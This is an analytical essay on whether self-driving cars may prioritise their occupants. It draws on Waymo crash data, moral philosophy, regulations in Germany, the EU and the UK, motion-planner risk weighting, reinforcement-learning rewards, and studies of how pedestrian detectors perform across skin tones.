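1. Self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, for people outside as well as for passengers.
2. Many people will refuse to use them unless they put their passengers first.
3. The people who refuse will go on driving or riding in ordinary cars, which will kill more people than even-handed programming would save.

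Therefore regulators should allow occupant priority.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned in 2016 that requiring self-driving cars to minimize deaths could delay their adoption and so cause more deaths than it prevented. This argument depends on self-driving cars being safer than human drivers, which was a forecast at the time. By 2026 there was a good deal of evidence for it, at least for one company's cars.

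By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes in which someone was injured | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
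|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

The figures have remained stable as mileage has grown. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, summarized on Waymo's blog, found reductions in injury crashes of 92 percent for pedestrians and 82 percent for cyclists. Compared with today's traffic, both riders and people outside the car are safer. The drop for pedestrians is larger than the drop for injury crashes overall, the opposite of what one would expect if Waymo were protecting its riders mainly at pedestrians' expense.

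People in other vehicles seem to have gained less than Waymo's riders. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95 percent rarer than the human benchmark, while those that set off one in any vehicle were 82 percent rarer. Subtracting the first group of crashes from the second leaves those in which only someone else's airbag inflated, which were about 56 percent rarer. This fits Berkey's expectation that people in ordinary cars will get a smaller share of the safety gains, but it doesn't show that Waymo's software favors its riders. Of the 79 crashes with an airbag deployment, 34 were front-to-rear collisions, and many of these were presumably human drivers running into a Waymo.

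### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo chose the method and published the results, which is a reason for caution, but the crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data. The benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32 percent that people never report to the police. Without the correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63 instead of 93, and Waymo's 7 crashes would still be 89 percent lower.

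The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference. Waymo says no public mileage data exist for a similar comparison with sober drivers only.

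Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Each year in the United States, about 7,000 pedestrians die and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles. At that rate, human drivers would kill fewer than one pedestrian in 271 million miles, though the number is probably higher on city streets. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 55 fewer than expected. This is encouraging, but the figure combines people inside and outside the vehicles.

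The record also covers only certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. Other companies may do worse. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every American company that reports driverless crashes, but it compares the mix of crash types and gives no rates per mile.

Self-driving cars can behave dangerously even when they rarely crash. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, regulators began examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because robotaxis had continued to pass stopped school buses after a software fix. Waymo reported no collisions when it announced the fix. Children getting off those buses would still have been at some risk, which injury statistics can't show unless a car hits one of them.

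Waymo's published crash comparison has another gap, which matters more for the debate about occupant priority. It counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car, because police records treat human-driven vehicles the same way. In a second case of Berkey's, a small car has stopped across the road in front of a self-driving SUV. The SUV can hit a concrete wall, which gives its passenger a 30 percent risk of serious injury and a 2 percent risk of death. Or it can swerve across the oncoming lane, which will probably leave its passenger unhurt but creates a 70 percent chance that the driver of an oncoming truck will swerve into the small car, very likely killing both people inside. The SUV would then have caused a fatal crash without touching anything. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars do this, but the comparison would not reveal it if they did.

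### Would riders really refuse?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Waymo's cars put their riders first and that even-handed programming would have prevented all seven of their pedestrian injury crashes. Pedestrians would be better off with the even-handed cars unless the change drove riders away. If it sent more than 7.5 percent of the miles back to human drivers, the human drivers would cause more than seven new pedestrian crashes and wipe out the gain. So if people really would refuse even-handed cars in any numbers, the argument from lost lives is hard to answer. (The calculation assumes that those trips would still take place by car, while some people would take a bus or walk.)

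The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people would refuse to ride in a car that doesn't put them first. Waymo reported more than 100,000 riders in Houston within about six months of opening there and nearly 150,000 in Dallas. It advertises fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, and probably few riders asked whom the car would sacrifice. Berkey's prediction that people will accept fair programming if they know how safe the cars are looks more plausible now than when he made it.

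This is only a partial test, because nobody has offered the public a choice between a robotaxi that puts riders first and one that doesn't. People may also be pickier about a car they buy for their children than about a 15-minute ride. A competitor could exploit that by advertising occupant priority, but then the advertising would have created the demand, and a rule binding every manufacturer would remove the temptation. Families could still keep their old cars, though nobody knows how many would do so for this reason.

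### Everyone may buy the same protection

The remaining defense appeals to equal opportunity by arguing that an advantage is fair if everyone may have it, and that anyone may buy or hire a self-driving car. People who stay in ordinary cars would then have no complaint, since they could switch and would make the roads safer by doing so.

Berkey finds this persuasive if the safer car costs no more than the ordinary one. But legal permission to buy the safer car is little help to someone who can't afford it. Falling robotaxi fares would address only part of his objection, because people crossing the street don't get a passenger's protection, however cheap the ride.

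There is also a problem if everyone buys the protection. In the cliffside case, suppose the bus were self-driving too and put its own passengers first. It could move back into its lane slowly enough to stay on the road, hitting the car and seriously injuring or killing the person in it. The car's priority would then be worth nothing to its owner. Two vehicles that each put their own passengers first can leave both groups worse off than two designed to keep total harm low, as heavier vehicles did in the arms race over weight. Universal access would remove the unfairness between rich and poor drivers, but also most of the advantage that made the protection attractive.

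### Berkey's principle of fair risk distribution

Berkey proposes that manufacturers should distribute the risks of motor vehicles as equally as possible among everyone they might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Lowering everyone's risk is such a reason, and reducing the total harm generally is too, even if some people don't benefit. His proposal therefore avoids the usual objection to equality, that it could require making some people worse off without helping anyone.

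These exceptions make the principle less demanding than it sounds. If reducing total harm comes first, fairness matters only in choosing between programs that reduce harm about equally well. Berkey thinks the two aims will rarely conflict, because least-harm programming tends to spread risk evenly. In his two cases, putting the passenger first is both less fair and more deadly, so we can't use them to judge how much fairness matters on its own.

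The principle is harder to defend when pedestrians are involved. Berkey suggests that it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even when this is the only way to protect several occupants from very serious harm. Minimizing total harm would seem to favor swerving, so he must be relying on the idea that the people who bring the danger to the road should bear more of it.

Berkey also limits what his principle demands of companies. Each has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that prioritize their occupants. Once one company has done so, he thinks it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because customers would otherwise buy from the first company, so holding back would protect nobody. This is realistic about competition, but it gives every manufacturer a motive to claim that another company did it first. Berkey adds that the law would ideally forbid occupant priority.

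### Those who bring the danger

The legal scholar George Fletcher developed the idea of reciprocal risk in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither has a special complaint about the risk. A pilot flying over a house endangers the people in it, who pose no comparable risk to him. Fletcher argued that people should be able to recover damages when someone injures them by imposing a risk greater than any they impose in return.

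A pedestrian is in much the same position as the people in the house. She can dent a car or startle its passengers, but she is very unlikely to kill them. Fletcher was asking who should pay after an accident, not whom a machine should protect during one. Still, if passengers owe her compensation because they put her at far more risk than she puts them, it would be odd to let them increase her risk to protect themselves.

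In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this test. A woman who never drives still gets her groceries by truck and may need an ambulance. Robotaxis that injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do would seem to work to her advantage too. But the system must also be fair to her, and giving passengers priority makes it less fair because she loses some protection that they gain.

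Reciprocity is difficult to apply because passengers differ in how much they chose. A child on the way to school did not decide to put a car on the road. For some blind people, who can't drive, a robotaxi may be the only way to travel alone. These passengers are less responsible for the danger than a healthy adult who hails a ride to avoid a ten-minute walk. A car can't sort its riders by how good their reasons are, and it shouldn't. It can only follow a general rule, and the one that fits the reciprocity argument is that using a powerful machine brings a duty to limit the danger to people without one.

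That duty also applies to human drivers. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, whom Borenstein and colleagues quote, argue that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer for third parties. If Waymo's safety record holds up elsewhere, people who object to risky cars on behalf of pedestrians may have their strongest case against human drivers.

Borenstein and colleagues are concerned with a subtler way of shifting the burden, which is to expect people outside the car to adapt to it. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng advised pedestrians in 2018 to be lawful and considerate around self-driving cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the cars were supposed to prevent deaths without everyone else having to change their behavior. Others have suggested that cyclists carry electronic beacons so that cars can find them. A beacon could prevent some crashes, but the cyclist would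 have to pay for it and give up privacy, and engineers might come to rely on it. A cyclist whose beacon had a flat battery could then be in more danger than before anyone had beacons. Borenstein and colleagues would consider requiring developers to show that their cars are safer for people outside them than human drivers are, though in 2020 they knew of no legislation that specified how.

### How governments have answered

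Germany addressed the question early, when its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued 20 rules in 2017. The rules require a car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. Foley & Lardner's *German Regulators Craft Guidelines Addressing the Ethical Issues Raised by Driverless Cars* highlights their ban on distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission allowed general programming to reduce the number of injuries, but it prohibited offsetting one victim against another. It also wrote that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

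That last rule is Fletcher's idea in another form, and it counts against putting passengers first. It is less clear who is "not involved." A man sitting outside a café surely qualifies, but a woman crossing the road is arguably taking part in traffic.

The commission did not want programmers to settle true dilemmas in advance. It reasoned that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but that a court may find him not to blame, given the emergency. As quoted in Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us*, the commission held that such judgments, which courts make afterward, can't readily be programmed. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* takes its headline from an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge: "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies." Yet even if programmers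 don't settle these dilemmas in advance, a car's programming will make some outcomes of a collision more likely than others.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving follows the commission only in part. The accident-avoidance system must be designed to prevent and reduce harm and must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law doesn't mention numbers of victims or whether passengers may come first. Sitting in a car isn't a personal characteristic in the way that age is, so the text doesn't rule out putting passengers first. Daimler's 2016 claim that German law forbids this rested on broader principles about human dignity. The Constitutional Court had applied those principles in 2006 when it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners.

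The European Union's rules are more direct. In 2020 the European Commission's expert group, which Bonnefon chaired, recommended that regulators treat dilemmas as part of the wider question of how cars distribute risk, and that they correct for the greater vulnerability of some road users. Two years later the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It repeats the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics and adds that a vehicle must not put the protection of people inside it above the protection of people outside. A manufacturer that openly programmed such a vehicle to save its passengers first could not get it approved. The regulation doesn't require exactly equal weight, however, and would permit a car to favor pedestrians.

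Britain has left more to later decisions. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at using them to improve road safety in Great Britain overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

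"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the human average Waymo uses, since it excludes drunk drivers. But neither aim in the Act requires every group of road users to benefit. The hypothetical rule that saved 100 occupants and killed 30 people outside the car would improve road safety overall. The statement could rule it out by protecting pedestrians and cyclists separately, as the European expert group recommended, but the Act does not require this.

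### The choices a car makes on every trip

Laws about unavoidable deaths apply to events that hardly ever happen. De Freitas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that a real car could seldom detect a dilemma in time or control the outcome well enough to carry out its choice. A dilemma in which the car can predict that it will save exactly one of two people assumes far better information than most cars have in a crash.

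A self-driving car must constantly choose how fast to drive and how much distance to keep. On a half-mile street lined with parked cars, the trip takes 60 seconds at 30 miles an hour and 72 seconds at 25. If a child steps out 15 meters ahead, a car that needs half a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can just stop in time from 25 miles an hour, but from 30 it hits the child at about 18. Driving at 25 to avoid that collision delays the passengers by 12 seconds and hardly affects their safety.

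When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist, its passengers' safety can conflict with the cyclist's. A wide pass protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, so a car that put its passengers first would leave the cyclist less room. It could also wait behind the bicycle until the other lane was clear, which would only delay its passengers. Borenstein and colleagues ask whether ride services, which value efficient routes, will consider the volume of bicycle traffic when planning trips, a decision that could affect more cyclists than any rule about whom to hit.

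The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how much an ordinary software setting can matter. In March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber hit and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary federal investigation, cited by Borenstein and colleagues, the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. But Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behavior. It relied on the employee at the wheel to step in, but the system was not designed to alert her.

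Saving Herzberg would not have required anyone in the car to die. Uber had a real reason for its braking setting, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag is unpleasant to ride in and may get hit from behind. But the setting reduced those problems for the people in and behind the car by giving anyone in front of it less protection on every mile the computer drove.

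## How driving software divides risk among road users

Uber's engineers reduced protection for people in front of the car by switching something off. A motion planner, the part of driving software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, can have a similar effect with everything switched on and working as designed. This happens when an engineer writes "minimize risk" but measures only the risk to the car.

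Designs vary, but many planners follow the same steps.

1. Predict where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Because people can change course, the prediction is a range of likely positions.
2. Generate candidate paths for the car, each with its own speeds.
3. Score each path. The score, called a cost, adds up whatever the engineers want the car to avoid, such as crashes, delay and jerky braking.
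4. Follow the cheapest path for a fraction of a second, then start again with fresh sensor data.

The occupants can gain their advantage in step 3. Engineers commonly define risk as the probability of a collision times its severity. If severity is scored from 0 to 1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash with a severity of 0.5 is a risk of 0.0005.

A collision usually injures a cyclist more severely than the people in the car because she and her bicycle weigh less than the car and she has no metal around her. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) first calculates each party's sudden change in speed by multiplying their closing speed by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a cyclist weighing 90 kilograms with her bicycle meet at 30 kilometers an hour, the cyclist's speed changes by about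 28 kilometers an hour and the car's by less than 2. A formula fitted to American crash records then converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles.

A car and a cyclist can have different estimates of the probability that they will collide, because nobody on the road knows the true probability and each estimate depends on what is visible from that position. For example, a self-driving car might overtake a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cut in ahead. The car's sensors have tracked the other vehicle throughout, so the maneuver looks safe from the car, but the other driver may not know the car is there until it appears in front of the hood. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues, treats this as a difference in risk. Surprise is not itself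 danger, but a startled driver may brake or swerve, which can cause a crash.

### Whose risk the planner counts

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, most earlier planners either measured risk only from the car's point of view or assumed it was the same for everyone. The researchers compared three ways of calculating the cost of risk.

- Egoistic cost is the average risk that the other road users pose to the car.
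- Altruistic cost is the average risk that the car poses to them.
- Collective cost is the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

The planner adds one of these to a penalty for straying from the intended route and speed. A hypothetical example with two paths past a cyclist shows how much the choice matters.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car | 2 | 3 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 10 | 4 |
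| Egoistic cost | 2 | 3 |
| Altruistic cost | 10 | 4 |
| Collective cost | 6 | 3.5 |

The egoistic planner picks path A, and the other two pick path B. Compared with path B, path A lowers the car's risk by one unit, to 2, and raises the cyclist's by six, to 10. The egoistic planner leaves the cyclist's risk out of its calculation, even though nobody has decided that the passenger matters more than the cyclist. The 10 would also be left out if the engineers had assumed that the car and the cyclist face equal risk, because the planner would then use the car's 2 for both.

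A company could strongly favor its passengers and still choose path B. If it counted the cyclist's risk at one fifth of the passenger's, the total weighted risk would be 4 for path A and 3.8 for path B. It would choose path A only if it counted the cyclist's risk at less than one sixth. Leaving the cyclist out of the formula is therefore a more extreme policy than many defenders of occupant priority would need.

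The altruistic planner makes the opposite mistake. If there were also a path C, with a risk of 9 to the car and 3 to the cyclist, the altruistic planner would switch to it, lowering the cyclist's risk by one unit but raising the car's by six. The collective planner would stay with path B.

Even the collective formula counts each vehicle as one road user, no matter how many people it carries. In Berkey's cliffside case, the bus would get no extra weight for the 31 people aboard.

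### Simulated junctions and highways

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three planners in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 taken from recordings of traffic on an American highway. They ran the altruistic and collective planners at three levels of uncertainty among other road users about what the car would do next. The egoistic planner ignores that uncertainty, so they ran it only once per scenario.

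Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent, while total risk stayed the same or fell. Switching from the collective to the egoistic planner would therefore transfer risk from the car to other people by changing only the formula.

In one left turn at the T-junction, the egoistic car turned before another vehicle reached the junction, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let it pass. The altruistic planner still had the highest total risk, because it put its own car in considerably more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did.

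Passengers lost almost no time under the collective planner. At the T-junction, their car covered about 52 meters on average, less than a meter short of the egoistic car. When merging among drivers who could predict its movements well, it got slightly farther than the egoistic car because it could safely take a smaller gap. If real traffic works the same way, a company could not easily argue that counting other people's risk slows the ride.

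But the other vehicles in the simulations follow fixed tracks and never brake for the self-driving car, whereas a real driver would probably slow down for a car that turned too early. The simulations also can't show whether surprising a driver leads to a crash, which is the main reason to care about that driver's point of view. The researchers also set the uncertainty levels by hand, because models of what other road users expect a self-driving car to do are still at an early stage.

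The researchers describe scenes involving other vehicles, not cyclists or pedestrians, and expect a better severity formula to make the risks more unequal. The gap for a cyclist could therefore be much larger than the reported percentages. The study supports premise 2, that protecting users raises the risk to people outside. It has no data on class or race, so it neither supports nor weakens premises 3 and 4.

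### Principles that conflict

Minimizing total risk can leave one person with nearly all of it. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore built a planner that combines several principles. The Bayes principle lowers the average risk. The equality principle reduces the differences between people's risks. The maximin principle minimizes the severity of the worst possible injury, however unlikely it is. The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk to people who created the danger. The planner also sets a maximum risk, which the car may exceed only if every available path does.

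According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected in a 2023 comment that some of these principles had been taken out of context and could directly conflict. A survey question in a doctoral thesis, Geisslinger (2024), *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, happens to illustrate the conflict. In option A, one person has an 80 percent chance of an injury of severity 0.6 and another person is safe. In option B, the first person has a 70 percent chance of an injury of severity 0.4, and the second has a 20 percent chance of the worst possible injury, 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both options. Equality favors option B, where the two risks are 0.28 and 0.20. Maximin favors option A, where no injury can exceed 0.6.

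Someone has to choose the weights the planner uses to settle such conflicts. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted every principle equally in their 2022 tests and left the real values to a future social consensus. For his thesis, Geisslinger averaged the answers of 247 people, mostly male and mostly German, which gave weights of 53.5 percent for Bayes, 34.7 percent for maximin and 11.7 percent for equality. He concedes that an average of conflicting views is a compromise rather than a consensus.

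He then ran this combination through 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside planners that followed a single principle, a selfish planner that minimized only the car's own risk, and one that ignored risk when scoring paths. The table adds up the injuries from all the simulated crashes, with 1 standing for the worst possible injury to one road user. (The figures for other vehicles come from subtracting unprotected people from everyone outside the car.)

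| Planner | The car | Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk in the score | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

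Replacing the selfish planner with the combined one cut the harm to unprotected people by more than half, but raised the harm to the self-driving car by about 6 percent and to other vehicles by about a third. By these figures, other vehicles took on twice as much of the shifted harm as the self-driving car did, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift from vulnerable people to the self-driving car. This matters for Berkey's argument about people in ordinary cars, because a planner can be much fairer to pedestrians and do nothing for a family in an old sedan.

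These results also seem to strengthen the objection that the principles conflict. Maximin, which is supposed to protect whoever would be harmed most, led to more harm to unprotected people than selfishness did. Equality protected them best but led to about a third more total harm than Bayes. Bayes alone did about as well as the combination, so adding the other principles brought little benefit here and required choosing weights.

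These results rest on few crashes, so a difference of two points could come from a handful of severe collisions. The handmade scenarios are also deliberately hard. In the 2022 tests, with equal weights, harm to everyone outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

### Who is responsible, and who is in a hurry

Geisslinger and colleagues couldn't test the responsibility principle, because the traffic in their simulation never reacted and so couldn't share responsibility for a crash. The principle could work against pedestrians. If someone breaks a traffic rule by stepping into the road, the planner gives less weight to her risk, though never zero weight. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from running in front of cars that they know will stop. They also assign some responsibility to every motor vehicle because its weight makes it dangerous, which is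 close to Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risk. But a person whose street has few crosswalks has more reason to cross where she shouldn't, so the rule, though neutral in its wording, would probably apply most often to people in neighborhoods with bad streets.

Weighing delay against risk is a less obvious way to favor the occupants. Most planners do this, and the person at risk may not be the one in a hurry. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The further the car falls below its target speed, the more risk the planner accepts, and eventually the car overtakes. When risk is capped at 1 in 10 million, the same planner keeps the car behind the scooter.

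A lower ceiling doesn't always make traffic safer. Harm across the 2,000 scenarios fell from 15.21 with no ceiling to 12.00 with a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 when Geisslinger tightened it to 1 in a million. He suspects the cause is again the traffic that doesn't react, which may hit a car that slows or stops in front of it.

### Software that learns from rewards

Some driving software learns through reinforcement learning instead of using a formula to score paths. The program tries out actions in a simulator, collects rewards and penalties, and gradually settles on behavior that scores well. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained such a program on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. One version had to limit a risk score based on Geisslinger's Bayes, equality and maximin principles. A selfish version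 had to limit only the risk to itself. They trained each version with three limits, from strict to loose.

| Cost limit | Risk to the car, selfish | Risk to the car, ethical | Risk to others, selfish | Risk to others, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

At the two stricter limits, the ethical version was safer than the selfish one for both the car and everyone else, which suggests that the trade-off in the other studies is not inevitable. Li and Okhrin think cooperative driving makes the whole situation safer. At the loosest limit, the trade-off returned, and the ethical car ran a higher risk than the selfish one. The results also varied so much from scene to scene that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

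A third version, trained for ordinary driving with no separate penalty for risk, exposed others to a risk of 0.398, at least two and a half times the selfish version's figure. Geisslinger's table shows the same pattern. A car programmed to protect only itself still avoids most of the crashes that would hurt other people, so whether the selfish planner lowers everyone's risk or shifts risk onto others depends on what it replaces.

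The ordinary rewards contain value judgments too. Li and Okhrin's program earned 25 points for arriving, lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, and lost 15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or driving off the road. Engineers choose such numbers to make training work and surely don't believe that driving off the road is as bad as killing a cyclist, but the program learns from the numbers regardless of what the engineers meant by them.

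In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), researchers removed the penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles and retrained three driving programs. One learned to make as much forward progress as possible, largely regardless of everyone else on the road. Another, whose goal was written in ordinary language about car accidents, had the most collisions with people outside vehicles. The third, which also learned from judgments about how a scene might become dangerous, protected them best. In this test, the goal of avoiding car accidents didn't extend to people without a car, even though it sounds as if it would protect everyone.

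All these methods can protect only the people the car detects. Li and Okhrin assume that the sensors report everyone's position accurately. If a detector misses a pedestrian, both the ethical cost and the selfish cost omit her risk.

### Weights in cars on the road

Research planners are easy to inspect because their developers publish the formulas and often the code. The software in cars that carry the public is harder to inspect, and even Waymo's crash record doesn't show how the software weighs a rider's risk against a pedestrian's. The American developers Waymo and Cruise have published accounts of their safety methods. Geisslinger notes that such reporting has been largely voluntary and suggests requiring companies to report on ethical choices in a similar way. Companies could reasonably object that full disclosure would hand their software to competitors.

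Driving software may not have a single weight for dividing risk that could be disclosed. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* that current planning systems typically rely on rigid rules, which struggle to balance legality, efficiency and comfort. A rule such as "leave 1.5 meters when passing a bicycle" divides risk implicitly. In a neural network, the balance may be spread over millions of numbers that no one can read as a policy.

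Watching the cars drive wouldn't settle whom they protect. Geisslinger found that his selfish and ethical planners chose nearly the same path in any one scene, and that the difference in injuries showed up only over many scenes. In a few scenarios, though, his Bayes, equality and maximin principles led to paths averaging more than 10 meters apart after two seconds. He proposes collecting scenes in which principles, including the selfish one, produce clearly different paths and using them as a standard test. An inspector could then see whom a car protects without reading its code.

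## Unequal detection of pedestrians

In practice, the seemingly neutral rule "brake for every pedestrian" means braking for every pedestrian the detector finds. If the detector finds adults more reliably than children, the rule protects adults better, even though nobody chose to favor them. Passengers lose little when the detector misses a child, so a developer has less selfish reason to make sure it finds every child than to make sure it finds every truck.

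### How researchers train and score a detector

To train a detector, people first draw a box around every pedestrian in thousands of street photographs. The detector, a neural network, then proposes its own boxes. A formula called a loss measures how far its boxes are from the human-drawn ones, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Each labeled person usually counts equally, so groups that rarely appear in the photographs have little influence on how the network is adjusted.

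Researchers test the detector on photographs it was not trained on. It gives each box it draws a confidence score between 0 and 1, and they discard boxes below some threshold. They count a pedestrian as found if a remaining box overlaps enough with the box a person drew around that pedestrian. Overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. If two boxes of 10,000 pixels each share 7,000 pixels, they cover 13,000 together, so their overlap is 54 percent. That meets the usual standard of 50 percent but not a stricter one of 75 percent.

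The miss rate is the share of the pedestrians present that the detector fails to find:

miss rate = missed ÷ (found + missed)

A detector that misses 30 of 200 pedestrians has a miss rate of 15 percent.

The miss rate depends heavily on the confidence threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. One older detector, ALFNet, missed 7 percent of them with no threshold and 61 percent with a threshold of 0.75. A low threshold finds more people but also causes more false alarms, so the car may brake for a shadow. False alarms mostly harm passengers and the drivers behind them, while misses mostly harm pedestrians. The choice of threshold therefore divides risk between these groups, much as Uber's emergency braking setting did.

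### The 2019 study of skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested whether detectors work equally well on pedestrians with light and dark skin. They used BDD100K, a collection of driving photographs from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sorted pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns. Types 1 to 3 counted as light and 4 to 6 as dark. Labelers could not classify small figures consistently, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 people with light skin and 100 with dark skin in the main test set.

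Eight versions of two standard detectors were scored by average precision, which rewards finding people and penalizes false alarms. When a detection counted only if its box overlapped the pedestrian's true box by at least 75 percent, the average score was 67.1 for light-skinned pedestrians and 55.9 for dark-skinned ones. When 50 percent overlap was enough, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally often but placed their boxes less exactly around dark-skinned people. A badly placed box could distort the car's estimate of where someone is, but it is much less dangerous than no box.

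Wilson and colleagues then looked for causes. They removed everyone who was partly hidden, in case dark-skinned pedestrians had more often been hidden in crowds, and a gap of 12.5 points remained. The gap also appeared in daylight, so darkness didn't explain it either. At night it reversed, but the night photographs included only 15 dark-skinned pedestrians.

The training photographs also contained about three and a half times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned ones. When the researchers weighted one detector's errors on dark-skinned people three times as heavily, its strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for dark-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 for light-skinned ones. The gap shrank by only about a point, but detection improved for both groups.

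The main weakness is the small test set. By the researchers' calculation, a score based on 100 people could be off by as much as 17 points, and confirming a gap of 5 points would take thousands more pedestrians. They also tested what they called "research-grade" detectors, not the software of any car on the road.

### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) was a larger test of eight detectors, using 8,311 photographs from four driving datasets. The researchers labeled many of the pedestrians by sex, age and skin tone, then calculated the detectors' miss rates. The first version of the study, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported a miss rate 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians. Later versions, the last titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reported a miss rate 0.44 points higher for light-skinned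 pedestrians.

Nearly all of the original gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. According to the first version, each missed exactly 38.78 percent of dark-skinned pedestrians, a coincidence that suggests a data-processing error. In the final version, both missed less than 4 percent of dark-skinned pedestrians in dry weather. The other six detectors already had an average gap of only about a quarter of a percentage point in the first version.

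The first version attracted press coverage, and reporters objected that the researchers had not tested real driverless cars. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, replied in an interview quoted by Just Auto that car companies use existing open-source models, so "their models must also have similar issues." That conclusion was hasty, as the disappearance of the skin-tone gap shows. Companies can also train on their own footage and add other sensors. Zhang's reply is more convincing for problems that any camera would have, such as a small body filling only a few pixels.

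The two studies agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Li and colleagues used the 50 percent overlap standard, under which Wilson's team also found almost no difference. The studies are not fully independent, though, because Li's team reused 3,513 skin-tone labels that Wilson's team had collected.

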